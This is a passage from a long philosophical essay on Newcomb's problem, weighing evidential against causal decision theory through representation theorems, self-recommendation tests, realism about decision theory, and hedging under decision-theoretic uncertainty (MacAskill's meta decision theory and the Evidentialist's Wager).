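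A causal decision theorist can accept all this as an account of how welcome different pieces of news would be. She would be delighted to learn that she was going to take one box, and her preferences among pieces of news can satisfy all of Jeffrey's axioms. She only denies that she should choose the act that would be the best news. The theorem can't show that she is wrong, because it is about how preferences relate to one another, not which preferences should guide a choice.

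Not all of Jeffrey's axioms are obvious either. One of them, Impartiality, helps to extract probabilities from preferences, and Jeffrey wrote of it that "The axiom is there because we need it".

Causal decision theorists have theorems too. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce proved one that is general enough to cover both theories. It deals with what you believe and prefer on the supposition that you choose a particular option. The option's value is V if you suppose it as you would take in a piece of evidence, and U if you suppose it while holding fixed whatever the option can't affect. Joyce favours the second kind of supposition for choices, but he has to argue for it separately.

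Since both theories have a representation theorem, the existence of one can't show which theory is correct. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) also gives a reason to doubt that these theorems justify expected value at all. On the usual interpretation, your credences and utilities are whatever numbers fit your preferences. If your preferences don't match the calculation, the numbers in it aren't yours, so it can't give you a reason to change your preferences. A theorem interpreted this way therefore can't help a player decide how many boxes to take.

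Easwaran also considers the argument that people who maximise expected value will almost certainly do better over a long series of choices. He objects that a series can be good overall and still contain bad choices. Also, no finite series guarantees success, so we would still need to explain why a high probability of doing well matters more than, say, avoiding the worst result. The obvious explanation is that we should maximise expected value, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

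### Whether a theory recommends itself

Another test is to use a decision theory to choose a decision theory. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a theory self-recommending if it permits its own use, and self-undermining if it doesn't. He argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct, since it could never be irrational for an ideal reasoner to use the correct account of rationality.

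Pettigrew prefers this test to arguments about sure losses. For example, a follower of maximin would take 1 unit of utility for sure over a bet that gives 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise. She would also take 1 unit for sure over a bet that gives 3 if it doesn't rain and nothing otherwise. She ends up with 2 units, but taking both bets would have guaranteed her 3. Pettigrew replies that a tool can work badly in one situation and make up for it in others, so to judge maximin fairly, we have to weigh its performance across all the situations in which someone might use it. Weighing good results against bad ones is a decision theory's job, so he thinks we should use each theory to weigh its own results.

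He imagines that you will choose between two options, each with a payoff in each of two possible states, but you don't yet know the payoffs. Savage's version of expected utility theory passes the test. In every problem you might face, it picks an option with the highest expected utility by your present credences, so no other theory can have a higher average expected utility across those problems.

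Buchak's risk-weighted theory often fails by its own standard. Suppose your credence in one of the states is 0.3, all the possible payoffs are equally likely, and your risk function is r(p) = p². By your own risk-weighted calculation, you would do better to choose with a less cautious function, such as r(p) = p^1.5.

Pettigrew warns that passing this test isn't enough to show that a theory is correct. A theory that lets you choose anything passes, because it also lets you use any theory, including itself. Even maximin passes, because you might face a problem in which both options give the lowest possible utility. The worst case is then equally bad whichever theory you use, so maximin can't rank another theory above itself.

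He leaves EDT and CDT for future work, because his proof for Savage's version assumes that the states are independent of the options. This assumption fails when there is a predictor, since the theory you use can affect what is in the boxes or be evidence about it.

CDT does badly on the test when the prediction has yet to be made. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it "not self-recommending", a term they trace to Brian Skyrms in 1982 and to Meacham. In the example of Casey's pill, she should stop using CDT before the scan, by CDT's own standard. But once the predictor has filled the boxes, CDT recommends itself, because using it gets her $1,000 more than using a theory that recommends one-boxing.

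EDT recommends itself in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but not in every problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe a wealthy AI system that trades shares and faces a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a company scandal. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and can predict perfectly whether the system would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message, which explains all this and asks for the money, in two situations:

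- There is no scandal, and the researcher predicts that the system would pay.
- There is a scandal, and the researcher predicts that it would refuse.

If the system follows EDT, it pays when it gets the message, because paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal and that it will lose $100 million instead of $150 million. But it would get the message in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal, so its average loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A system that would refuse gets the message only when there is a scandal, and loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average. Before the researcher makes the prediction, EDT therefore recommends using a theory on which the system would refuse, such as CDT.

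Eva would also be better off with CDT in Newcomb Coin Toss. Applying the test to problems from earlier sections gives these results:

| Problem | Does CDT recommend itself? | Does EDT recommend itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, before the prediction | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, after the prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, before the prediction | No | No |
| Newcomb Coin Toss, before the game | Yes | No |
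| The message about the scandal, before the prediction | Yes | No |

Someone who never expects to meet a predictor can keep using either theory. For anyone else, the result depends on which problems they expect to face and how much is at stake in each, so the test doesn't clearly favour EDT over CDT.

It may still favour a theory of policies over both. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the correct theory should recommend its own use. Otherwise, people might do worse by coming to believe the correct theory, and we might have to hide decision theory textbooks from the people we love. They think a theory that recommends abandoning it deserves credit for revealing its flaws but is not a strong candidate for the correct theory. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another.

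Pettigrew's argument doesn't show that those causal decision theorists are wrong. In his set-up, a theory affects your utility only through the options it leads you to pick. Casey's theory also affects whether the predictor gives her a million dollars. She can believe that CDT is right about every choice she will face and still have a good reason not to be someone who follows it. Pettigrew allows that it might be irrational to use a correct theory that is too complicated for you, since you might never work out its advice. A two-boxer can say that cases with predictors are another exception, because predictors respond to people before those people choose.

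### Verdicts on cases and general principles

Much of the argument about Newcomb's problem relies on verdicts about particular cases. One-boxers point out how foolish Causey looks with his finger in the outlet, two-boxers can point to Evidentia and her stun gun, and MacAskill relies on our reaction to the bomb. Many philosophers use reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting verdicts and general principles until they agree, giving some weight to both.

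Some critics think this method gets decision theory backwards. They argue that saying you should take one box just means that the reasons for taking it outweigh the reasons against, so feeling sure of that verdict isn't a further reason to take one box. They compare the method to playing an unfamiliar dice game because playing seems obviously right, and then choosing probabilities for the dice that make the game look profitable, instead of working out the probabilities before deciding whether to play.

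On this view, verdicts are useful only for finding reasons. Most people think that Susan should smoke in the Smoking Lesion, apparently because we shouldn't choose things just to get good news. Many also think that you should stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma with your twin, because your twin is certain to do the same as you. But that looks very much like choosing something to get good news, so anyone who holds both verdicts has to decide whether evidence about your twin is a reason after all, or whether you somehow control what your twin does.

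Functional decision theory gives both verdicts because it treats you and your twin as the same algorithm. The critics would ask whether there is an independent reason to think that you are an algorithm, since it would be backwards to believe this because it lets you stay silent. Similarly, a one-boxer would have to defend using evidential probabilities without relying on how absurd it seems to walk away with $1,000, and a two-boxer would have to defend the dominance principle without relying on how absurd it seems to leave $1,000 behind.

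A defender of verdicts can reply that a strong feeling about a case may be a sign of a good reason that nobody has put into words yet. For example, someone's first impressions of strangers can be reliable even if they can't explain those impressions. But people have often found out whether they were right about a stranger, and nobody has ever checked a verdict about Newcomb's problem against a known correct answer.

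That is a good reason not to rely heavily on verdicts about predictors, but the critics seem too strict about more ordinary cases. We can be more confident that the firefighter should take the middle door than that any general principle explaining why is true. If a principle implied that she should stop and recalculate while people died, most of us would rightly reject it. Principles also have to seem plausible to somebody, and "don't leave a certain $1,000 behind" and "do what you expect to go best, given that you do it" both seem plausible to many people. So setting verdicts aside wouldn't end the dispute, although it would make clearer what each side has to defend.

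Jesse Clifton and another AI safety researcher argue in a forum post that we can't avoid relying on intuitions by choosing the theory that "wins". They agree that it is bad to follow a strategy that you are certain is worse for you than another one. But to avoid such strategies, you only need to behave as if you were maximising expected value with some credences and utilities. This doesn't require you to calculate expected values, and it doesn't determine which credences you should have. You could even have imprecise credences, as long as you followed a suitable rule for choosing among plans.

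Avoiding sure losses gives even less guidance in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is infallible, one-boxers and two-boxers can each describe the other's choice as a sure loss.

The post also rejects choosing whatever has worked well in the past. Past success is a guide to the future only if whatever produced it continues, and we need some principle for judging when it will. Justifying that principle by its own past success would be circular. Clifton and the other researcher conclude that everyone needs some principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses, that they accept because they find them compelling and not because the principles have been shown to work well.

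### Whether there is a correct theory to find

A realist about decision theory thinks that one criterion of rightness is correct whatever anyone wants or believes. For a realist, aiming at the correct decision means trying to discover a fact and act on it. You could reason carefully and still fail, just as you might get a difficult sum wrong.

One reason to doubt realism is that no criterion can satisfy both Don't Make Things Worse and No Self-Effacement. Kenneth Arrow proved a similar result about voting, that when there are three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings into a single ranking satisfies all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. People generally respond by choosing a method based on which conditions matter most for the election they are holding. Few conclude that one method must be the correct one and that we just haven't identified it. Perhaps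 we should choose a criterion of rightness in the same way we choose a voting method.

A realist can answer that we often discover a conflict between two of our beliefs about something without concluding that the thing doesn't exist. Someone might think that it is always right to maximise happiness and always wrong to torture people. If she then imagines a case in which only torture would maximise happiness, she will probably give up one of these beliefs, but she needn't give up the belief that some acts are right. Likewise, two-boxers can give up No Self-Effacement and still believe that there is a correct criterion.

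So the conflict between the principles doesn't refute realism, but realists still have to explain what makes a criterion correct and how anyone could tell. If two alien species disagreed about how many protons a carbon atom has, they could examine some carbon, and if they disagreed about whether pawns can move backwards, they could look up the rules of chess. How they could settle a disagreement about Don't Make Things Worse is much less clear. Some realists say that facts about what we should do can't be explained in other terms, which may be true but doesn't help anyone work out how many boxes to take.

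A blog post, *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, argues that there is probably no fact about which theory is best. Its author compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language, in which the answer depends on what you want to do. The obvious definition of a better decision theory is one that leads to better outcomes for the person who uses it, but the post lists eight ways to make this precise. Four of them show how much depends on the definition:

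| What "better" could mean | Better option in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
| A miracle changes only your choice, and you end up richer than you would have been | Two-boxing |
| The people who actually choose this way are richer | One-boxing |
| A miracle changes how you are made at the start, and you end up richer | One-boxing, if the predictor examines you later |
| Programmers who build agents to choose this way produce richer agents | One-boxing, if the predictor examines the agents later |

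The first definition favours CDT and the second favours EDT. According to *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, once you say precisely which you care about, there is nothing left to argue about. For an anti-realist, aiming at the correct decision can only mean working out what you want from a decision and choosing whatever achieves it. An engineer who wants her machine to leave with a lot of money can then build a one-boxer, and no further question remains about whether one-boxing is rational.

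A reader of the post objected that people in earlier centuries might have thought the same about physical materials. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists all had useful ways of thinking about materials, and none seemed best for every purpose, but modern chemistry turned out to be far better than any of them. There might also be a far better decision theory that no one has found yet. Another reader answered that chemistry was better for predicting and making things, whereas most people who argue about decision theory don't say what a better theory would be better for.

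The post is convincing about engineers, who know what they want to build, but less convincing about someone standing in front of the boxes. She can understand all eight definitions and still wonder which should guide her. She wants as much money as possible, but that doesn't determine whether she should compare her winnings with other people's or with what she would have got by choosing differently. An anti-realist has to say that nothing outside her own attitudes settles this. Clifton and the other researcher think she could still reason about it, just as people who doubt that there are moral facts can still examine and change their moral views.

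Perhaps each side is right by its own standard. Lewis called the one-boxers' conception of rationality "V-rationality" and his own "U-rationality". Everyone can agree that one-boxing is V-rational and two-boxing is U-rational, and a pluralist thinks there is no further question about which is really rational. Lewis wasn't a pluralist. He thought it rational to take both boxes, though he allowed that true rationality might be a third kind that nobody had thought of.

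Pluralism explains why neither side can persuade the other, and why neither seems to be making a simple mistake. But the player still has to choose between one box and two. If a pluralist tells her to aim at the correct decision, she will have to ask whether that means the V-rational one or the U-rational one, which is the same question she faced when told to maximise expected value.

### What philosophers' answers show

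In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, and about 31% one-boxing. The readers who wrote to *Scientific American* in the 1970s preferred one-boxing by more than two to one, so philosophers seem more inclined to take both boxes than people who read about the puzzle in a magazine.

This is weak evidence that two-boxing is correct, because the gap is small and most professional philosophers don't specialise in decision theory. Philosophers may have learned good arguments that the magazine's readers hadn't heard, but they may also have learned which answer their teachers preferred. We also can't tell from the figures how many philosophers accept CDT. Eells thought EDT recommends two-boxing, and some one-boxers may accept a theory of policies instead of EDT.

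The survey doesn't show that there is no correct answer either. Experts have disagreed for a long time about many questions that turned out to have one. But they often disagreed because they lacked evidence, and in Newcomb's problem both sides already agree about the predictor, the money and who ends up richer. An anti-realist can fairly ask what else they could discover. A realist can answer that mathematicians may also have all the information they need and still take centuries to find a proof. But mathematicians nearly always agree that a proof is correct once they have checked it, while decision theorists don't agree on what would count as a proof that one-boxing is rational.

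The disagreement makes it hard to justify being certain. Someone who is sure she should take both boxes has to think that many careful people have made a mistake she hasn't, even though many of them know her arguments well. That may be true, but they could say the same about her.

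## How to choose while unsure which theory is correct

Suppose that after reading these arguments you have a credence of 0.8 in CDT and 0.2 in EDT. You know how reliable the predictor is and what each choice pays, but you don't know which theory is right. Philosophers call this decision-theoretic uncertainty. The boxes are already in front of you, so you can't wait for someone to resolve it.

You could follow CDT because you think it is more likely to be correct. You could give both theories some weight, depending on how likely each is to be correct and how much is at stake if it is. Or perhaps you should do what the correct theory requires, whether or not you know which theory that is.

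### Following the likelier theory

People often treat moral theories in the first way. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty call this rule My Favourite Theory. It is easy to apply and never requires you to compare how much a choice matters under one theory with how much it matters under another.

If you follow the theory you think is most likely, your choice can depend on how you count theories. Suppose your credence is 0.6 in CDT and 0.4 in EDT, so you take both boxes. But causal decision theorists disagree among themselves, and you might divide your 0.6 into 0.35 for Lewis's version and 0.25 for Gallow's. EDT is now the most likely single theory, so by this rule you should take one box, even though you are still 60% confident that you should take two. You can avoid this problem by choosing the option that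 is most likely to be correct instead.

Neither rule accounts for the stakes. If you are 51% confident of CDT, you should take both boxes under either rule, even when the visible one contains only a stick of gum and the opaque one may contain a cure for a million children. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, reject My Favourite Theory for moral questions. They think that, where possible, you should average how strongly each moral theory favours an option, weighting each theory by your credence in it.

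### Doing what the correct theory requires

There is a case for ignoring your doubts about which theory is correct. EDT and CDT are already theories of what to do when you lack information, and a false theory doesn't become a good guide because someone has some confidence in it. If CDT is correct, a person who takes one box because she has some credence in EDT has made a mistake, though an understandable one.

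This answer gives you a criterion of rightness, but you can't use it as a decision procedure until you know which theory is correct. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) also argues that it doesn't fully capture what you should do. In one of the paper's cases, the predictor is 99% reliable, the visible box contains $980,000 and the opaque box may contain $1,000,000. Both options have an evidential expected value of $990,000, so under EDT it doesn't matter which you choose. Under CDT, one-boxing costs you $980,000. Even someone who is 90% confident of EDT should surely take both boxes, since she loses nothing by EDT's standard.

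In a companion case, the visible box is empty. Under CDT, both choices are then equally good, but under EDT one-boxing is $980,000 better, so someone who is 90% confident of CDT should take one box. If you should simply do what the correct theory requires, at most one of the verdicts in the two cases can be right, because the correct theory, whichever it is, permits either choice in one of them.

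They also imagine that a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000, in which our descendants prove which decision theory is correct. Reading it costs $5, and you will forget it after you choose. If EDT is correct, paying for the book and then taking one box is worse than just taking one box, and if CDT is correct, the same is true of taking both boxes. So neither theory requires you to buy the book, but with people's lives at stake it would be reckless not to buy it.

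MacAskill and colleagues concede that these cases show only that some sense of "should" depends on your doubts about decision theory, and they are unsure which sense. With moral uncertainty, we can distinguish what morality requires from what it is rational to do given your moral doubts. That distinction doesn't help here, because EDT and CDT are themselves theories of what is rational. Someone deciding how to do the most good could still use it by treating evidential and causal utilitarianism as rival moral theories, but someone playing for money can't.

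A supporter of the third answer could call the person who buys the book sensible and still deny that rationality required her to buy it. That seems to leave little to disagree about, since someone facing the boxes wants to know which choice is sensible.

### Adding the two values together

Nozick returned to his puzzle in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), where he observed that people's answers change with the amounts in the boxes. He proposed multiplying each option's evidential and causal expected values by weights, adding the results and choosing the option with the highest total:

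Decision value of A = w₁ × V(A) + w₂ × U(A)

He also added a term for symbolic utility, an idea from his 1991 lecture *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*. An act can take on some of the value of what it stands for, as when someone washes his hands compulsively because it symbolises freedom from guilt. In Newcomb's problem, someone might leave the $1,000 partly because doing so stands for not being greedy.

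Nozick's weights are not credences. He thought that both principles have some genuine authority and that neither is adequate alone. By contrast, MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, uses your credences in the theories as the weights. He calls the result meta decision theory:

Meta expected value of A = P(EDT) × V(A) + P(CDT) × U(A)

Nozick's formula looks like the one in meta decision theory, but his theory is a rival to EDT and CDT, so if he is right, both are false. Meta decision theory allows one of them to be entirely correct and gives a way to choose while you don't know which. MacAskill objects that Nozick can't explain where his weights come from or why we should add the two values. If the weights are credences, adding the weighted values is the usual way of averaging over things you are unsure about.

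To see what the weighted rule recommends, take a 90% reliable predictor and put a sum s in the visible box. One-boxing is then ahead by $800,000 − s in evidential expected value, and two-boxing is ahead by s in causal expected value. Let e be your credence in EDT, with the rest of your credence in CDT. You should take one box if:

e × ($800,000 − s) > (1 − e) × s

Both sides contain −e × s. Cancelling it leaves e > s ÷ $800,000.

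| Sum in the visible box | Credence in EDT above which you should one-box |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.125% |
| $100,000 | 12.5% |
| $400,000 | 50% |
| $600,000 | 75% |

These cutoffs are calculated here rather than taken from Nozick or MacAskill, and they assume that a dollar of V counts as much as a dollar of U. With the usual $1,000 in the clear box, you should take one box if you are more than 0.125% confident of EDT. With $600,000 in it, you should take one box only if you are more than 75% confident of EDT. A worse predictor also raises the cutoff. If the predictor is right only 51% of the time, you need to be more than 5% confident of EDT to take one box, even with the usual $1,000.

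You can also use the rule to work out how much to pay for the book from the future. Suppose you think the theories are equally likely and the visible box contains $600,000. Without the book, you take both boxes. If EDT is correct, that mistake costs you $200,000. Since your credence in EDT is 0.5, you should pay up to $100,000 to find out whether it is correct.

### Whether people already choose this way

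MacAskill thinks that we already hedge between the theories without noticing, and that this explains why our verdicts on different cases seem to conflict. Most people agree with CDT about Susan and the Smoking Lesion, but with EDT about Egan's Psychopath Button. In Egan's case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them and is almost sure he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT he should press, because pressing can't turn him into a psychopath, but most people think he shouldn't.

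If EDT is correct, Paul would be giving up his life for a fairly modest benefit, whereas Susan's stakes are less unequal. MacAskill tests this explanation by changing Susan's stakes. In his version, the lesion makes people burst into flames on their thirty-fifth birthday, Susan only slightly wants a cigarette, and her birthday is tomorrow. He thinks it is now clear that she shouldn't smoke, although smoking still has no effect on whether she has the lesion.

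MacAskill also describes a Newcomb problem with equal stakes. The visible box contains $10, the opaque box may contain $20, and the predictor is infallible, so EDT favours taking one box by $10 and CDT favours taking both by the same amount. MacAskill used to be a committed one-boxer, but he feels almost no inclination to take one box here. He concludes that the appeal of one-boxing in the usual problem supports only a small credence in EDT. MacAskill and colleagues report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

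This evidence has other explanations. In *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, a 2013 forum post, MacAskill reverses the case with the gum. A transparent box contains a cure for a million children. An opaque box contains another such cure and a stick of gum if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. He thinks you should obviously take both boxes, because so much is at stake if CDT is correct. Yudkowsky replied that people don't really believe the predictor is perfect. Unless the predictor is very nearly perfect, a one-boxer risks a million lives for a stick of gum, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes.

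Yudkowsky is right about the gum. But MacAskill says he would reach the same verdict if the gum were replaced by the lives of ten thousand more children. In that version, EDT recommends one-boxing as long as the predictor is right more than about 99.5% of the time. The case with $600,000 in the visible box is a better test, because EDT recommends one-boxing there even with a 90% reliable predictor.

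Schmidtz and Wright describe a different doubt that could lead to the same choice. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no effect on what is in the opaque one. If they couldn't rule out an effect, they would take only the opaque box, because so much money is at stake. Suppose a causal decision theorist has a credence q that her choice determines what is in the opaque box, with 90% reliability. She should then take only that box if q is greater than s ÷ $800,000, the same cutoff as before. So if someone leaves the $1,000, we can't tell from her choice whether she has a 0.2% doubt about CDT or a 0.2% doubt that the contents of the box are independent of what she chooses.

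### The Evidentialist's Wager

With enough money in the visible box, the weighted rule usually favours two-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the rule nearly always favours EDT for people who care about others, even if those people are almost sure that CDT is correct. Their example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. The visible box contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take only that box.

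Their first premise is that you shouldn't be nearly certain of CDT, because intelligent and well-informed people disagree about it. To reject this premise, you would have to be nearly certain that every theory that takes account of correlations between people's choices is false. Giving EDT no credence because of its advice about the message in the company scandal wouldn't be enough, because functional decision theory also takes account of those correlations but doesn't recommend paying when the message arrives.

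The second premise is that other people who reason like you raise the stakes for EDT but not for CDT. By itself, your choice makes a difference of 8.8 lives in evidential expected value and one life in causal expected value. But the universe is very large, so many people may face similar problems at other places and times. If you take only the opaque box, that is evidence that people who reason like you will do the same and find ten doses in theirs. You don't cause any of this, so it is irrelevant under CDT. It is also irrelevant to someone who cares only about her own patients, which is why the argument addresses altruists.

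The third premise is that you should hedge, giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake if it is correct. Even with only 1% credence in EDT, you should take one box if the stakes for EDT are more than 11.25 times as high as they would be for you alone. If your taking one box makes it 1% more likely that each similar person does too, 1,025 such people are enough. For comparison, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length.

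Some people might tend to do the opposite of what you do. If they exactly balanced the people who choose as you do, everyone else's choices would cancel out, and your credence in CDT would determine what you should do. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence, and that you have no reason to expect most people to be your opposites. If most people were, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, so you would still be following EDT.

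Correlations can also lower the stakes for evidential decision theory. Suppose the visible box contains $10,000 for a good charity and the opaque box may contain $20,000. Your evil twin always chooses as you do, plays for half as much and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. Without him, one-boxing would be $9,600 better in evidential expected value. With him, it is only $4,800 better, while two-boxing is still $10,000 better in causal expected value. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that such cases are rare, because anyone who resembles one person probably resembles a great many others, and they won't all be playing for smaller sums and supporting opposing causes.

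An infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of you and, whatever you chose, infinitely many doses, so we couldn't compare the options by adding up the doses. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing expected value within larger and larger regions around you. An option is better if its expected value is higher in every region beyond a certain size. By this rule, altruists should take one box if they have any nonzero credence in EDT. However, the rule sometimes changes its ranking when the same people have the same lives in different places. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this is a serious drawback, but avoiding it would leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare.

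It seems suspicious that such a small credence could settle the matter. Even in a finite universe, if 10¹⁶ people faced this problem and each were 1% more likely to take one box if you did, a credence of about one in 880 trillion in EDT would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses the general problem of tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominating moral decisions. In the comments on his 2013 post, MacAskill says that if you solve this problem by bounding value in your decision theory, you should do the same when you weigh decision theories. But a bound strict enough to stop tiny credences from dominating would presumably also limit how much distant people can add to the stakes for EDT.

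### Comparing values across theories

To hedge, you need to compare what is at stake under one theory with what is at stake under another. This is notoriously hard in ethics. For example, if you are unsure whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, four lives may be at stake under a consequentialist theory, while pushing him may be forbidden under another. It isn't clear how many lives the prohibition is worth.

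MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is much easier for EDT and CDT. Since the theories disagree only about probabilities, a dose of the cure is worth the same whichever is correct, and we can use one set of utilities for both. If nothing outside the person determines those utilities, Joyce's representation theorem lets us derive them from her preferences. We look at what she prefers when supposing something trivially true, such as that it will either rain or not, because evidential and causal supposition can't differ in that case.

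This scale may seem to favour EDT unfairly. A similar proposal in ethics would say that average and total utilitarianism agree about how much is at stake in a world with only one person. Total utilitarianism would then have more at stake in any larger population and would nearly always win. "The Evidentialist's Wager" replies with the case of an evil twin, whose existence gives CDT the higher stakes. The scale therefore doesn't guarantee that EDT wins, although the paper expects it to win in practice.

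EDT and CDT don't require this proposal, though it is natural. Each theory only ranks your options, and its ranking stays the same if you multiply all its expected values by three. Two people could agree about how good every outcome is and still disagree about whether a dollar of V should count as much as a dollar of U. If a dollar of V counted three times as much, the cutoff with $600,000 in the visible box would fall from 75% to 50%. If we instead scaled the theories so that the same amount was always at stake under both in a choice between two options, you should follow the more likely theory.

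How much the choice of scale matters depends on the amount in the visible box. With $1,000 in it, a credence of about 1.2% in EDT would be enough for one-boxing even if you counted a dollar of U ten times as much as a dollar of V. With $600,000, a different scale could easily change the recommendation.

### Expected value one level up

Weiss's contrast between aiming for the highest expected value and aiming for the correct decision describes two ways to deal with decision-theoretic uncertainty well, though it doesn't separate EDT from CDT. If your credence in CDT is 0.8 and the visible box contains $1,000, taking both boxes has an 80% chance of being correct, and taking one box has a 20% chance. But taking one box has the higher meta expected value, because 0.2 × $799,000 is far more than 0.8 × $1,000.

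Choosing the option likeliest to be correct is plausible when every mistake is equally bad. When mistakes differ, the weighted rule can even recommend an option that is certain to be incorrect. MacAskill shows this with a case in which someone faces two Newcomb problems at once. Suppose you play one game with $1,000 in the visible box and another with $600,000, each with its own 90% reliable predictor, and your credence in each theory is 0.5. By arithmetic, the combinations worth considering fall short of the best one by these amounts:

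| | Shortfall if EDT is correct | Shortfall if CDT is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box in both games | $0 | $601,000 | $300,500 |
| Two boxes in both games | $999,000 | $0 | $499,500 |
| One box in the $1,000 game, two in the $600,000 game | $200,000 | $1,000 | $100,500 |

You should choose the last combination, even though both theories forbid it, just as you should leave both shafts open in the case of the trapped miners. If you insisted on the correct decision, you would have to give up a compromise that loses little and risk a large loss. On Nozick's view, the last combination may be the correct decision, in which case EDT and CDT are both wrong about it. MacAskill thinks this view leaves out the sense in which you know you are making a mistake.

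So expected value returns as the aim, but only if you accept a common scale for the theories. The question of which probabilities to use also returns. The formula for meta expected value uses your present credences in the theories, while an evidential version would use your credences given that you choose the option being evaluated. These credences can differ if your choice is evidence about which theory is correct.

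MacAskill gives an example about a woman called Sophie, who believes that what typical people do in Newcomb problems is good evidence about which theory is correct, and that she is typical. Her credence is 0.51 in EDT and 0.49 in CDT. She is almost certain that she will take one box and that the opaque box is full. The values of her options, in millions of lives, are roughly:

| | If EDT is correct | If CDT is correct |
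|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 2 | 2 |
| Two-boxing | 1 | 3 |

With her present credences, one-boxing scores 2 and two-boxing scores 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, so she should take one box. But her credence in CDT rises to 0.6 if she supposes that she takes both boxes. Two-boxing then scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so under the evidential version she should take both.

People who take both boxes in Sophie's situation save about a million lives on average, and people who take one save about two million. Followers of the evidential version take both, so they do worse by the test that one-boxers use against CDT. MacAskill concludes that the causal version is probably correct. He considers this some evidence for CDT itself, because it would be odd if one theory were right about choices and the other about how to weigh theories.

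An evidential decision theorist can reasonably reply that Sophie does badly on average because she gives CDT so much weight, and that taking both boxes makes her give it more. Someone who is certain of EDT would take one box. The example therefore shows that hedging can do badly by EDT's standard, but not that EDT is wrong. Such cases are also rare, because choosing how many boxes to take is hardly ever evidence about which decision theory is correct.

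### Whether the doubts ever stop

If you are unsure about EDT and CDT, you are probably also unsure whether to weigh them causally, weigh them evidentially, or follow the one you favour. You could weigh these rules against one another, but you would need another rule to do that, and you could doubt that rule too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that someone will solve it. Nozick's weights don't represent doubts, so his proposal doesn't create a regress by itself, but anyone who doubts the proposal can start one.

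One complaint about the regress is that it is arbitrary to consider your doubts about decision theories but ignore your doubts about how to weigh them. MacAskill answers that the same complaint would apply to EDT and CDT, under which you consider your doubts about the world but ignore those about decision theory. The only way to avoid drawing a line somewhere would be to ignore all uncertainty and do whatever is in fact best, which would make decision theory pointless.

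MacAskill also thinks you can often stop going up levels early, because all the rules you take seriously recommend the same option. The causal and evidential versions of meta decision theory rarely recommend different options, so someone who is unsure only between those two usually knows what to do. But he constructs a case in which someone is unsure whether to weigh theories by ordinary averages or more cautiously, and has the same doubt at every higher level. The recommended option switches each time she goes up a level, and he thinks there is no fact about which option is most rational for her.

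My Favourite Theory is a bigger problem because it often gives a different answer from the weighted rule. Suppose again that your credence in CDT is 0.8 and the visible box contains $1,000. The weighted rule puts one-boxing ahead by $159,000. Under My Favourite Theory, you follow CDT, which puts two-boxing ahead by $1,000. If you weigh the two rules by your credence in each and the stakes under each, you should take one box as long as your credence in the weighted rule is more than about 0.6%. But someone who thinks you should follow your favourite at every level will reject this second weighing too.

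Even if you have to accept some rule eventually despite your doubts about it, the case with the empty visible box suggests a reason not to simply accept CDT. If you are 90% confident of CDT and ignore your doubts, you might take both boxes, which gains nothing by CDT's standard and gives up $980,000 by EDT's.
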